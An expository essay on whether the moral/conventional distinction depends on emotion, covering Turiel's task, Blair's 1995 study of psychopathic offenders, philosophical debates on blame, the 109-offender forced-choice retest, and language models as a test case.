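# Can Language Models Tell Moral Rules from Conventions Without Emotion?

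## How psychologists separate moral rules from conventions

The moral/conventional distinction in psychology and philosophy separates moral rules, such as "do not hit other children", from conventions, such as "do not wear pyjamas to school". Breaking either kind of rule is wrong, and a child who does so can expect a scolding. To tell the two apart, psychologists ask people whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most people answer that hitting would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas would be fine.

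In the 1970s, Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, developed what is now called the moral/conventional task to study how small children think about rules. An interviewer describes a rule violation and asks whether it is wrong, how serious it is, whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority permitted it or if it happened elsewhere, and why. Philosophers later used the task in arguments about whether moral judgment requires emotion, largely because the psychologist James Blair reported in 1995 that psychopathic prisoners failed it.

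### Turiel against Piaget and Kohlberg

When Turiel began, the leading theories held that young children see all rules alike. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children start out equating morality with obedience to whatever rules an authority sets. In his view, as described in *Origins and Development of Morality* (Killen and Smetana, 2015), they become autonomous only at eight to ten, mainly through dealings with other children, who are their equals. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended the process over six stages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kohlberg held that children between about two and a half and six call an act wrong because they know that adults are likely to punish it, and mean little more than that by "wrong". In his theory, children learn to distinguish morality from convention much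 later.

Turiel was Kohlberg's student, and his doubts grew out of an unexpected result. In *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education*, Turiel and his early collaborator Larry Nucci recall that the work began as an attempt to analyse the step from Kohlberg's fourth stage to his fifth, where people supposedly learn to tell morality from convention. The step turned out to consist of something else, and children as young as four could already tell the two apart. Turiel concluded that morality and convention are separate domains of thought from early on, and that each grows out of its own kind of social experience. Psychologists call this social domain theory.

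A four-year-old who thinks that "wrong" means "forbidden" or "punished" should say that hitting is all right if a teacher permits it. If Turiel is correct, the child should say that hitting is still wrong.

He also needed to explain how such a young child could acquire the distinction. For *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1976) sent researchers into preschools in pairs. One taped a running description of each transgression while the other interviewed a child who had seen it. In the first four schools they recorded 98 events, 48 moral and 50 conventional. Children, almost always the victims, responded to 82.5 percent of the moral events, and about two thirds of those responses were emotional, with angry commands or crying. In all but four of the conventional events, only an adult responded, usually with a command or a request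 to behave. Adults reacted about as intensely to both kinds of event (average scores of 1.42 and 1.45), so the children could hardly have told them apart by how angry the adults got.

Nucci and Turiel treat the victim's response as information from which the child can learn that the act did harm. Someone who thinks morality rests on emotion could argue instead that a crying playmate may upset the child who watches, and that this distress may make hitting seem wrong. The preschool observations fit both interpretations equally well.

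### The questions and the answers that count

Suppose that one child pushes another off a swing, and that a third comes to school in pyjamas. The wording of the questions varies with the age of the respondents. Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012), in *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children’s Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind*, printed the ones they put to 70 American children aged roughly two and a half to four. In paraphrase, and with the "why" question that Turiel's interviews include, the main ones and the expected answers are these:

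| Question | Pushing a child off a swing | Pyjamas at school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it OK or not OK? | Not OK | Not OK |
| Should the child get in trouble, a little or a lot? | A lot | A little, or not at all |
| What if nobody had ever told the child it was wrong? | Still not OK | OK |
| What if all the teachers agreed that children could do it? | Still not OK | OK |
| What if it happened at home or at another school? | Still not OK | OK |
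| Why is it wrong? | It hurts; it is unfair | There is a rule; the teacher says so |

The opening question does no sorting, since both acts are wrong. It only establishes that there is a judgment to classify.

Seriousness separates the two items on average, but it is a poor criterion. Killen and Smetana point out that ratings of severity or deserved punishment need not reflect a moral evaluation. In experiments they cite, children judged it worse to push someone else off a swing than to jump off on purpose and get hurt. The children still judged harm to others as worse when the self-inflicted injury was more severe.

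The question about the teachers' permission matters most. A respondent who says that the push would still be wrong with permission shows authority independence. Smetana and colleagues use that label for a different question, whether the act would be OK if the teacher did not see it, and classify the permission question under "rule nonalterability". The two questions are not interchangeable, because a child might call an unseen push wrong simply because the teacher's ban is still in force, whereas permission removes the ban.

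The next criterion is generalizability, the judgment that the act is also wrong in other places and at other times. Home is a slightly odd place to test this for pyjamas, since people normally wear them there. A second school with a different dress code makes a cleaner comparison, and Turiel's approach also covers schools in other countries and the past and future.

Psychologists classify a violation by the respondent's answers about permission, place and time, which they call criterion judgments. The violation counts as moral for a respondent if she thinks the act is wrong, would still be wrong with permission (authority independent), and would be wrong in other places and times (generalizable). It counts as conventional if she thinks the act is wrong but would become acceptable with permission, and also in a different place. Mixed patterns, such as judging an act wrong even with permission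 but only at this school, fit neither definition.

The last question asks respondents to justify calling the act wrong. Turiel expected people to justify moral judgments by citing harm, injustice or someone's rights, and conventional ones by citing rules, custom, authority, punishment or the need for people to coordinate. These justifications matter a good deal when the respondent is a prisoner or a machine, because a respondent can learn to say that hitting is "still wrong" without knowing why, although they can also learn to say "because it hurts."

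### Where the questions came from

Turiel took his criteria from philosophers, who had been trying since the early 1950s to say what makes a judgment moral. R. M. Hare held that moral rules must be universalizable, meaning that their wording may contain no names or definite descriptions. Turiel predicted from this that a girl who morally condemns a push off the swing at her own school would also condemn the same push at a school in another country. The permission question owes more to Alan Gewirth. He argued that moral obligations are categorical, so nobody can escape them by appealing to personal wishes or to "institutional practices", and on this view a head teacher cannot cancel them.

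Philosophers had proposed other defining features of moral rules, such as that they override all other rules, or that breaking them brings guilt or the reproach of one's neighbours. Universalizability had opponents too, including Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that many moral judgments lack it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decades of work by dozens of authors came nowhere near consensus. So Turiel built his test from two disputed features. The test may still be a good one, but showing that a child gave the moral pattern of answers is different from showing that the child made a moral judgment, and later critics have challenged the inference from the first to the second.

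William Frankena noted that the opposite of "moral" is sometimes "immoral" and sometimes "non-moral", which covers judgments of prudence, law, religion or taste. The philosophers wanted to distinguish moral judgments from non-moral ones, whether or not the judgments were true, and the task has the same purpose. A man who thinks that people of different races must not marry, in any country and whatever the law allows, gives the moral pattern of criterion judgments, even though he is mistaken. According to the encyclopedia, researchers sometimes show that a judgment is moral and then wrongly write as though they had shown it to be true. A "correct" answer on the task means only that the respondent sorts the violation the way the experimenters do.

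### What young children answer

From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, psychologists ran the task many times with violations they took to be clear cases. The moral violations included unprovoked hitting and stealing, and the conventional ones included chewing gum in class and calling the teacher by her first name. The results overwhelmingly supported Turiel. Most children distinguished the two kinds by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. Killen and Smetana date the first signs to about age three, with more consistent answers at four. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* puts the number of studies in this tradition at more than 100.

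The same pattern appears outside American preschools. In Hong Kong, four- and six-year-olds from poorer families judged moral violations more serious than conventional ones, and more wrong regardless of place or authority. They justified these judgments by pointing to harm or unfairness to others. Children in Cartagena, Colombia, also distinguished harmful acts from breaches of convention.

One experiment in Killen and Smetana's review bears on whether children merely remember which acts adults condemn. The experimenter described acts to three-year-olds using nonsense words, so the children could not have heard anyone judge them before. The children judged an act as moral if the experimenter said it affected others' welfare and was wrong everywhere, and as conventional if it did no harm and adults forbade it only in some settings. This is decent evidence that children don't rely only on familiar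 words. The evidence would be stronger if harm had been the only clue, but the experimenter also indicated whether the act was wrong across contexts, which is close to one of the answers the task is meant to elicit.

Individual children's answers usually matched the researchers' sorting. In the 1976 preschool report, interviewers counted an answer as moral if the child thought the act wrong whether or not a rule existed. An independent judge's classification matched the child witness's in 43 of 46 events. In the published version, *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1978) reported 83 percent agreement, which is lower but still high for children of three to five talking about something they had just seen.

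Children's answers to the permission question are less clear-cut. Smetana and colleagues interviewed 70 children three times over a year about hitting, shoving, teasing and name-calling. The children said the acts were not OK in 93 percent of their answers at the first interview and 98 percent at the third. When asked about the same acts with every teacher's permission, they still said no 69 percent of the time at first, then 65, then 63. Those who better understood other people's beliefs and desires were more willing, six months later, to let the rule change. Children who give such answers may still distinguish moral rules from conventions. *Developmental changes and individual differences in young children's moral judgments*, by Smetana, Rote and colleagues, reports on 70 children of the same ages, very likely the same ones, who made the distinction at the first interview on every criterion,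 except that the younger ones did not do so for punishment. But about a third of the preschoolers' answers to the permission question let teachers make acts like hitting or teasing acceptable, which is more deference than the usual summary of the literature would suggest.

A recent experiment found that four-year-olds did not reliably treat conventions as more dependent on a teacher's authority than moral rules. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) showed 62 American four-year-olds short videos of moral violations, such as pushing, and conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas at school. As expected, the children rated the moral violations as worse. The experimenters then asked 30 of them whether the acts they had called bad would be okay if the teacher said so. The children answered "not okay" 70 percent of the time for moral violations and 64 percent of the time for conventional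 ones, a difference too small to be reliable. A study of 30 children could easily miss a modest gap, but the classic account predicts a large one, and a related earlier experiment had found the same result at this age.

Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, an encyclopedia entry from July, still write that three- and four-year-olds typically call hitting wrong even if adults have permitted it. A figure of 70 percent is compatible with "typically". The children in Yucel's experiment went wrong on the pyjamas, treating a convention as if no teacher could waive it. This can be called over-classification, which means treating a conventional violation as a moral one and calling it wrong even when it is permitted. The claim that most children separate the two kinds of rule by age four therefore holds up well for the whole set of questions, but less well for the permission question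 alone.

### Emotion, psychopathy and language models

It is still unclear what children use to draw the distinction, and Dahl and Srinivasan list this among the field's open questions. They note that much research on children gives reasoning the central role, while leading researchers on infants and adults trace moral judgment to quick, emotional intuitions. The view that moral judgment depends on emotion is called sentimentalism.

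Affect means emotional response, and in this debate mainly distress at another's suffering. The standard example is empathy, which Killen and Smetana describe as an affective response that arises from awareness of another person's emotional state and resembles what that person feels. But "affect" can refer either to felt emotion, such as the experience of being upset, or to an internal state that has the effects of emotion, such as drawing attention to the victim or making one reluctant to hurt anybody, whether or not it is felt. In humans the two normally occur together, so psychologists have had little reason to separate them.

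Some evidence suggests that affect at least accompanies the distinction. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* reports a bodily difference in both age groups, and Yucel and colleagues summarise the research as showing greater arousal at moral violations. A sentimentalist would predict this result, but it would also occur if people first recognised the harm and then got upset about it.

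A better test would be to study people who lack the affect, such as people with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion, lack of remorse and antisocial conduct. Researchers usually score it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), developed by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their files, and gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items, for a total between 0 and 40. North American researchers commonly count a score of 30 or more as psychopathy, while some European researchers use a lower cutoff. Some items concern callousness and shallow affect, and others impulsiveness or a criminal record, so two people with the same total can differ quite a lot in how much they feel for a victim. If people with high scores could not tell moral from conventional violations, sentimentalists would have a strong argument, though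 it would depend on the missing affect being the cause rather than some other feature of psychopathy.

Language models offer a test from the opposite direction. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting the numbers after each prediction so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. They then train it on human preferences. People write example answers or pick the better of two, and the training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The model does not learn, as a child might, from being pushed off a swing or being upset by a playmate's crying. If it still gives the right criterion judgments, even for violations it has not met before, then it seems that a respondent can draw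 the distinction without feeling distress at a victim's pain. Sentimentalists can reply that the people who wrote the text and chose between the answers had emotions, so a model may be copying a distinction that came from human feeling. It is also disputed whether models themselves have anything like emotion, and a model with no felt emotion might still have internal states that serve some of the same functions.

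## Blair's 1995 study of psychopathic prisoners

James Blair, then a psychologist in London, put Turiel's questions to people with psychopathy. He expected that they would not distinguish moral rules from conventions. On his theory, children learn that hitting is wrong by reacting to the distress of the people who get hit. Psychopaths react weakly to other people's distress, so they should never have learned this properly.

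### The violence inhibition mechanism

Blair took the idea from research on animals. The ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt had described how an animal losing a fight can stop its attacker by displaying submission. As Heiphetz (2014) recounts, Blair proposed that crying and other signs of distress set off a similar "violence inhibition mechanism" in healthy people. This part of the theory has some direct support. According to the review *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder*, a sad face can stop children's aggression.

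In *Neuro-cognitive systems involved in morality* (2006), Blair, Marsh and colleagues describe how the mechanism would teach a child that hitting is bad. If a boy hits his sister and she cries, her crying or her sad or frightened face triggers the mechanism in him. His body becomes aroused, his attention goes to her, and the brainstem circuits that respond to threats become active, which usually makes him freeze. Any sign of distress will do this, even without violence. But when he has just hit her, he is thinking about hitting when the reaction occurs. After enough of these episodes, the thought of hitting triggers the reaction by itself, and the boy, who already found her crying unpleasant, now finds the idea of hitting her unpleasant too.

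This account doesn't require the boy to feel upset. Arousal, attention and freezing could function as an emotion even if no experience accompanied them.

In *Putting cognition into sociopathy* (1995), Blair and his colleague John Morton rejected the view that moral socialisation works through punishment. Blair explains why in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*. A smack rarely comes at the moment of the offence, and it comes only when somebody willing to use force is around, so the child tends to connect the pain with the parent who delivers it. The victim's distress, by contrast, is there whenever the child does something antisocial, according to Blair.

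That last claim is a little strong. In the preschools that Nucci and Turiel observed, children responded emotionally to only a little over half of the moral violations. Some of those responses were angry commands, whereas Blair's mechanism responds to sadness and fear. But a child can still learn from a signal that comes only some of the time, particularly if conventional violations almost never produce it.

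The theory can explain how people answer the permission question. A teacher who allows hitting removes the rule, but the thought of a crying child is as unpleasant as before, so hitting still seems wrong. Talking in class has no victim. Blair and colleagues suggest that people call it wrong because they expect somebody to get angry, and that they stop expecting this once the teacher allows it. The theory can also explain how people justify their answers. The amygdala, a brain structure that links events with good and bad outcomes, strengthens the representation of whatever activated it. Someone who wonders why hitting is bad will therefore tend to think of the victim's pain.

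The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected in 2002 that the mechanism would lead people to judge too many things wrong. Earthquakes also leave people crying, so the thought of an earthquake should become unpleasant in the same way, yet people think earthquakes are bad, not morally wrong. Blair and colleagues accept the point and answer that an act is wrong, and not merely bad, when somebody intends the harm. But people blame drunk drivers, who intend no harm. Blair and colleagues reply that people treat the foreseeable results of getting drunk as part of what the driver intended. Whether or not this reply works, the amended theory is a weaker form of sentimentalism than the original, because it makes judgments of wrongness depend on an understanding of intentions as well as on a reaction to distress.

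### The questions and the answers

Blair tested ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic offenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all of them faced charges of murder or manslaughter, and the psychopaths were of normal intelligence. Writers usually call them prisoners, but *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes them as patients in psychiatric hospitals with the legal classification of Psychopathic Disorder. In English law, that category included many people who would not score as psychopaths on the PCL-R. Comparing two groups of violent offenders in custody was sensible because neither a violent crime nor confinement could by itself explain a difference between them.

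Blair used the usual stories about schoolchildren, although his respondents were grown men. In the moral stories, a child hit another child, pulled another child's hair, smashed a piano or broke a playground swing. In the conventional ones, a boy wore a skirt, two children talked in class, a child walked out of the classroom without permission, and a child turned his back on the teacher. For each story, Blair asked whether the act was OK, how bad it was, and why it was bad. He then asked whether it would be OK if the teacher had said beforehand that anybody at the school could do it. His questions therefore tested authority independence but not generalizability.

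The non-psychopathic offenders answered much as ordinary adults do. They judged the moral violations to be more serious, and wrong even with the teacher's permission, but accepted the conventional violations if the teacher allowed them. The psychopaths treated the two kinds of violation alike and did not reliably rate the moral ones as more serious. The most telling difference was in their answers about the teacher's permission. Blair notes that normally developing children distinguish the two kinds of violation best on this question, while psychopaths distinguish them least. John Danaher's summary for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, reports that the psychopaths were also less likely to focus on the harm when justifying their answers.

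Blair predicted that psychopaths would treat moral rules as conventions, but he found that they treated conventions as moral rules. He reasoned that if a psychopath has no unpleasant reaction to the thought of hitting, only the rule makes hitting wrong for him, so he should think hitting is fine if a teacher lifts the rule. Many accounts of the study say only that psychopaths can't tell moral rules from conventions.

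| | Hitting, if the teacher allows it | Talking in class, if the teacher allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Most people | Still wrong | Fine |
| Blair's prediction for psychopaths | Fine | Fine |
| What the psychopaths tended to answer | Still wrong | Still wrong |

The psychopaths gave the normal answer about hitting. But they still condemned talking in class and the boy wearing a skirt after the teacher had allowed both, so they classified too many acts as moral violations.

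### Did the psychopaths want to look reformed?

In *Psychopaths and blame*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2013) calls these results "somewhat mysterious" and reports Blair's explanation. According to Blair, the prisoners hoped for early release and wanted to show that they now respected rules. He thought they saw all rules as mere conventions but said that every rule must hold no matter what anyone says.

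It is a reasonable guess about people in their position. A patient in a secure hospital often has no fixed release date, and his chances of getting out depend on what clinicians think of him. He could easily think that an interviewer asking about right and wrong would report back to the clinicians.

But the non-psychopathic offenders were also in custody, and they judged talking in class acceptable if the teacher allowed it. If the hope of release makes people strict about every rule, it should have made them strict too. Blair could answer that psychopaths are more willing to fake their answers to make a good impression. The PCL-R includes items on lying and manipulation, so high scorers are disproportionately people who do both. This would explain why only the psychopaths treated conventional rules as moral.

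But it also weakens the main result. Suppose a man understands that talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it, but says "still wrong" to all eight stories to impress the interviewer. His answers will be the same as those of a man who sees no difference between the two kinds of violation. Blair's conclusion requires that the psychopaths were insincere about how strict they were, yet revealed their real view by being equally strict about everything. It is hard to see how the permission question alone could establish both.

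The best defence of Blair is probably that a prisoner who saw the difference between moral and conventional rules would have had no reason to hide it. Saying that children may talk if the teacher lets them wouldn't make him look less reformed, and it sounds more sensible than saying that they may not. A prisoner who couldn't tell which answers were harmless would forbid everything to be safe. If so, the psychopaths gave uniform answers because they couldn't make the distinction, and those answers were strict because they wanted to look reformed. Psychopaths with the same deficit but nothing to gain from looking reformed should then give uniformly lenient answers, and Blair tested nobody like that.

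The justifications are better evidence for Blair's account. Mentioning the victim's pain would help an offender seem reformed, since "it hurt the other boy" is easy to say and sounds like remorse. Yet the psychopaths gave this kind of justification less often than the other men did. That would be strange if they were skillfully faking reform, and it fits the idea that the victim's pain didn't readily come to mind. However, the finding only concerns what ten men mentioned, and someone can know a reason without mentioning it.

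Levy notes another interpretation, that the answers were sincere and psychopaths regard all norms as moral. This fits the criterion judgments quite well but not the justifications, since people who considered talking in class a moral matter would presumably say whom it harms or wrongs. These men moralised everything according to the permission question, but rather little according to their reasons. Turiel expected the two measures to agree, and a respondent for whom they disagree fits neither of his categories.

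Over-classification also occurs in people with no reason to impress a clinician. The American four-year-olds whom Yucel and colleagues tested mostly denied that a teacher could permit things like wearing pyjamas to school. They may have been unsure how far a teacher's authority goes, or have stuck to their first answer. An adult who finds the question odd could do the same, and a murder suspect might well find a question about a boy in a skirt odd.

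Later researchers tested Blair's explanation with a forced-choice version of the task, which removed the advantage of being strict. Among the 109 offenders who took it, overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

### Psychopathic tendencies in children, and autism

Studies of children provide another check, because a child at school is not trying to get out of a secure hospital. In 1997 Blair compared children with psychopathic tendencies to children who had other emotional and behavioural problems, and got results similar to those for the adults. In 2001 he, Monson and Frederickson studied moral reasoning in children with emotional and behavioural difficulties. Blair describes the same pattern in both studies as in the 1995 one. The children with psychopathic tendencies were least likely to distinguish moral from conventional violations when they were asked to imagine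 that no rule forbade the act, which is when other children distinguish them best.

These results make it less likely that the hope of release explains everything. They would be better evidence about over-classification if Blair's summary distinguished the two ways the gap between moral and conventional judgments can shrink. A child may judge hitting acceptable if the teacher permits it, as the theory predicts, or judge talking wrong even if she permits it, as the adults did.

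It is also uncertain whether shallow emotion caused the children's difficulty. Blair cites as support several studies that found similar problems in antisocial children generally. But many children who fight and steal aren't callous. If they also have trouble with the distinction, their trouble could come from something that antisocial children share, such as impulsiveness or a chaotic home, even without a weak response to distress.

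Blair reports that adult psychopaths have smaller bodily reactions to sad and fearful faces, as his theory requires. He also reports that they learn poorly from loud noises and electric shocks, and are bad at learning to avoid responses that bring punishment. By the 2006 paper, he and his colleagues had replaced the original mechanism with a broader system, centred on the amygdala, that attaches good or bad value to all sorts of objects and actions. This account fits the evidence on psychopathy better, but it makes the 1995 result harder to use as an argument for sentimentalism, because it implies that psychopaths differ from other people in a general form of learning as well as in their response to suffering.

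The stories do not isolate distress, since a child can smash a piano without making anyone cry. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* describes a more direct approach. The researchers asked people from the general public about frightening others separately from physically harming them, and found that psychopathy affected moral judgments. They argue that standard moral dilemmas often miss the effect because they test abstract principles and were not meant to single out a victim's distress.

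In 1996 Blair reported that autistic children passed the task, although they tend to have difficulty working out what other people believe and intend, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. This is evidence that people don't need theory of mind to separate morality from convention. According to Blair and colleagues, autistic children usually recognise emotional expressions as well as other children of the same mental age, so their response to distress is intact. Psychopaths show roughly the opposite combination, since they have no general problem with reasoning but respond weakly to distress. The results from the two groups suggest that reacting to a victim matters more for the task than working out what anyone is thinking.

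The argument is good but incomplete, because the autistic children in the 1996 study may have passed partly by knowing explicit school rules. The conventional violations were set in classrooms, where adults state the rules openly. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that autistic people have more trouble with conventions that nobody spells out. In one story, a stranger in a park hears a baby crying and checks inside its nappy in case it has hurt itself. Most people find this deeply inappropriate and can imagine the carer's fury, while autistic respondents have difficulty seeing the problem.

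There is also a tension with the answer to Nichols. Blair and colleagues write that children must develop theory of mind before they can understand that an act is morally wrong and not merely bad, but that nobody needs theory of mind to pass the moral/conventional task. Together, these claims imply that a child can pass the task without understanding moral wrongness, which is awkward for anyone who uses it to show that psychopaths lack that understanding.

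Fragkaki, Cima and Meesters (2016), in *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender*, gave a non-clinical sample of 277 Belgian and Dutch teenagers ten short stories about boys who did things like stealing a CD or kicking a dog to stop it barking. The teenagers said what the boy would feel afterwards, and then what they would feel in his place. Those with more callous and unemotional traits could identify the appropriate emotions in the boy, but they reported deviant emotions when they imagined doing the act themselves. This shows that someone can know which feelings are appropriate after a wrong act without expecting to have them. The study did not use the moral/conventional task, since the teenagers were not asked about permission.

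### Are psychopaths to blame?

Several philosophers took Blair's results to show that psychopaths are not responsible for what they do. Levy argued in 2007 that psychopaths think hurting people is wrong only because a rule forbids it, so for them assault is no more wrong than double-parking. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that "for psychopaths, all offences are merely conventional". People usually deserve much less blame for breaking a convention than for a moral wrong. A psychopath who injures someone would therefore deserve much less blame than an ordinary attacker, and Levy thought there were grounds for excusing the psychopath altogether.

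Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett had reached a very similar conclusion in 2004. They accepted that psychopathic offenders know what the law forbids, but they thought such offenders don't seem able to judge that an act is morally wrong, and that people who lack this ability are not moral agents. Levy, Fine and Kennett all hold that criminal responsibility requires moral responsibility, so their argument would also excuse psychopaths in court.

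Heidi Maibom replied in 2008 that psychopaths know enough to be morally and criminally responsible, because they are aware that there are norms against a wide range of acts and that breaking them can bring sanctions. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols argued similarly in 2007 that people think it fair to blame and punish those who break conventional rules, so even someone who saw the ban on assault as a convention could deserve blame for ignoring it.

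Levy answers this in his 2013 paper by arguing that conventions often have moral norms behind them. Jumping a queue is wrong partly because the other people in it have planned around the rule and reasonably expect everyone to follow it. Someone who can't see why their expectations matter also misses much of what is wrong with queue-jumping. He would then deserve only the blame that goes with breaking the most trivial conventions, such as rules of fashion. This answer has some force against Vargas and Nichols, but less against Maibom, because a man can know that an assault will put him in prison without having any view about the victim's reasonable expectations.

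All of this assumes that Blair's psychopaths saw moral violations as conventional, but their recorded answers don't show that. If they had thought that only a rule made hitting wrong, they should have said that hitting was fine once the teacher allowed it. They said that it was still wrong, and that talking in class was too. Levy's sentence about psychopaths is therefore the reverse of what Blair found on the usual criterion judgments. His claim fits better with the justifications, in which the psychopaths said less about harm, or with Blair's suggestion that they hid their real view. But relying on that suggestion means guessing what ten men would have said if they had been candid, which is a weak basis for excusing anyone from a murder charge. Levy has since acknowledged the problem, and asks why men who supposedly fail to grasp authority independence would attribute it to every rule.

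In 2011, David Shoemaker doubted that Blair's results could settle anything about responsibility, pointing to how much seriousness matters in Blair's version of the task. In a 2002 conference paper, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker had found that ordinary children stopped distinguishing moral from conventional violations when the two were matched for how serious they seemed. If that is right, a respondent who regards every violation as serious, or pretends to, might fail the task without lacking any special understanding of morality.

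Levy no longer rests his whole case for excusing psychopaths on whether they can tell moral rules from conventions. In the 2013 paper he argues that they deserve less blame even if they know what morality requires, because blame depends on what a person intends. To intend harm to a person as a person, he argues, one must understand what makes persons valuable, which involves grasping how a life extends through time. He cites evidence that psychopaths are poor at "mental time travel", the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future. On his view, a psychopath who attacks someone can intend harm, but the attack expresses at most what an ordinary person would express by harming an animal that is not a person.

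## The forced-choice retests with 109 offenders

Blair's ten psychopaths tended to answer "still wrong" about every act. The permission question couldn't show whether they saw no difference between hitting and talking in class or were only being strict. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl changed the task so that being strict would no longer help. They found that men with high psychopathy scores sorted moral from conventional violations about as well as anyone else.

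### What the offenders had to do

Aharoni and his co-authors tested 109 incarcerated offenders, more than five times as many as Blair, and compared them with healthy people outside prison. The offenders ranged from low to high in psychopathy, so the comparison did not depend on a cutoff between psychopaths and other offenders.

The researchers used a forced-choice version of the task. As Levy describes it, they gave each man a list of transgressions, told him that half were wrong independently of any rule, and asked him to work out which half. He could not impress anybody by condemning everything, because the instructions ruled that answer out, so his performance depended on how well he told the moral items from the conventional ones. Researchers later reused these items with GPT-4.

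The total psychopathy score did not predict performance. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that the data are insufficient to infer that psychopathic individuals cannot know what is morally wrong, but they did not claim that these individuals can.

The caution is justified, because a null result is weak evidence against effects the study was unlikely to detect. Ignoring the sign, correlations run from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). A study of 109 people has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.27, but only about a 30 percent chance of detecting a correlation half that size. The psychopaths in Blair's study hardly distinguished the two kinds of violation, which implies a large effect. The retest is good evidence against an effect of that size among men who take the forced-choice version, but it could easily have missed a small one.

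Intelligence did predict performance, explaining 54 percent of the variance, Levy reports. That means a correlation of about 0.73 if intelligence alone accounts for it. A correlation that high suggests that the men were solving something like a puzzle. A man who doesn't understand the abstract phrase "wrong independently of the rules" will sort badly however he feels about people getting hurt.

Some parts of psychopathy also predicted performance, though the total score did not. The PCL-R's items fall into four groups, called facets: interpersonal (such as lying and manipulation), affective (such as callousness and lack of remorse), lifestyle (such as impulsiveness), and antisocial (such as a history of offending). According to Levy, men who scored higher on the affective facet sorted less accurately.

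This finding matters more for sentimentalism than the headline result does. Sentimentalists have no particular reason to expect a long criminal record or a glib manner to make anyone worse at the task, but a total score mixes such traits with the one they care about. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of moral dilemmas, found that the four facets had contrasting associations with people's decisions, which a total could hide. However, testing several facets separately raises the chance of a fluke. More than one facet also predicted performance in the 2012 study, so shallow affect is not the only possible explanation for poor performance. The affective result is the best evidence for sentimentalism in this study, but one would want to see it replicated in a new sample before relying on it.

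### Strictness and discrimination

The same man could fail Blair's version and pass the later one. Suppose he rates four moral violations and four conventional ones from 1 to 7 for how wrong they would be even if the teacher allowed them. The researchers treat any rating of 5 or more as "still wrong". He gives each moral violation 6.5 and each conventional one 5.5.

All eight ratings are above 5, so he appears to think that every violation is moral. Yet he rated every moral act higher than every conventional one. If the researchers tell him that exactly four of the acts are moral, he picks the four he rated 6.5 and classifies all eight correctly. His score improves without any change in his opinions because the second version required him to compare the acts, while the first recorded only whether each rating was above 5.

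A second invented man rates everything 6. He also calls all eight acts moral in the free version, but under forced choice he has to guess. On average he sorts four of the eight correctly and gets a perfect score once in 70 attempts, since there are 70 ways to choose four acts from eight. Forced choice therefore distinguishes the two men, whose yes-or-no answers are identical.

Psychologists call the first man's problem response bias, a general tendency to give one answer, and the second man's a lack of sensitivity to the difference. Blair needed to show a lack of sensitivity, but his data on the permission question are what we would expect from either problem.

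On another of Blair's measures, the psychopaths also did not reliably rate the moral violations as worse than the conventional ones, though the first man in the example would have. But people who want to sound severe rate everything near the top of the scale, which narrows the gap between the two kinds of violation, and a small gap is easy to miss with ten men. The simplest reading of the two studies together is that strictness produced a good part of Blair's result.

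### Knowing what other people condemn

Levy thinks Aharoni and his colleagues removed one problem by creating another. He says Blair asked men whether an act was wrong regardless of the rules, while the forced-choice version in effect asked whether normal people would think so. A respondent told that half the acts are moral has to work out which ones the researchers have in mind, and he can do that by recalling what other people say.

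Levy compares this with an anthropologist, who may accurately predict which acts a community will condemn without condemning any of them herself. Philosophers used to discuss the similar case of the amoralist, who knows the moral rules and uses moral words correctly but doesn't accept the rules himself. On Levy's view, a psychopath who sorts perfectly may be an amoralist. He would know how people use the word "wrong", but he would lack moral knowledge because he does not himself believe that hitting is wrong.

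A third invented man, like the second, sees no difference between the two kinds of act, but he has noticed which ones upset other people.

| Invented respondent | His own ratings (moral, conventional) | Free rating, cut-off 5 | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, but sees a difference | 6.5 and 5.5 | All eight moral | 8 of 8 right |
| Sees no difference | 6 and 6 | All eight moral | 4 of 8 on average |
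| Sees no difference, but knows what others think | 6 and 6 | All eight moral | 8 of 8 right |

Forced choice distinguishes the second man from the other two, but not the first from the third. Levy and Aharoni disagree about which of those two the psychopaths resemble.

Levy adds that the instructions made the task easier. Once a man has found the moral half, he knows that the rest are conventional, so he can use the items he is sure of to settle the ones he isn't. Levy also uses the objection to explain why intelligent men did well and men with shallow affect did worse. On this account, intelligent men are good at picking up patterns in how others talk. When those patterns don't settle an item, a man has to rely on his own reaction, and men with shallow affect then do worse. This explanation fits both findings, although Levy worked it out after seeing them.

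The objection is weaker than it may seem, because anyone can report other people's opinions on any version of the task, including the original, and ordinary adults presumably sometimes do. If that possibility is enough to disqualify psychopaths who pass, it also weakens the inference from passing to moral judgment in everyone else. Sentimentalists had also predicted that psychopaths would fail. They can say afterwards that passing doesn't count, but they then need another test on which the missing emotion makes a difference.

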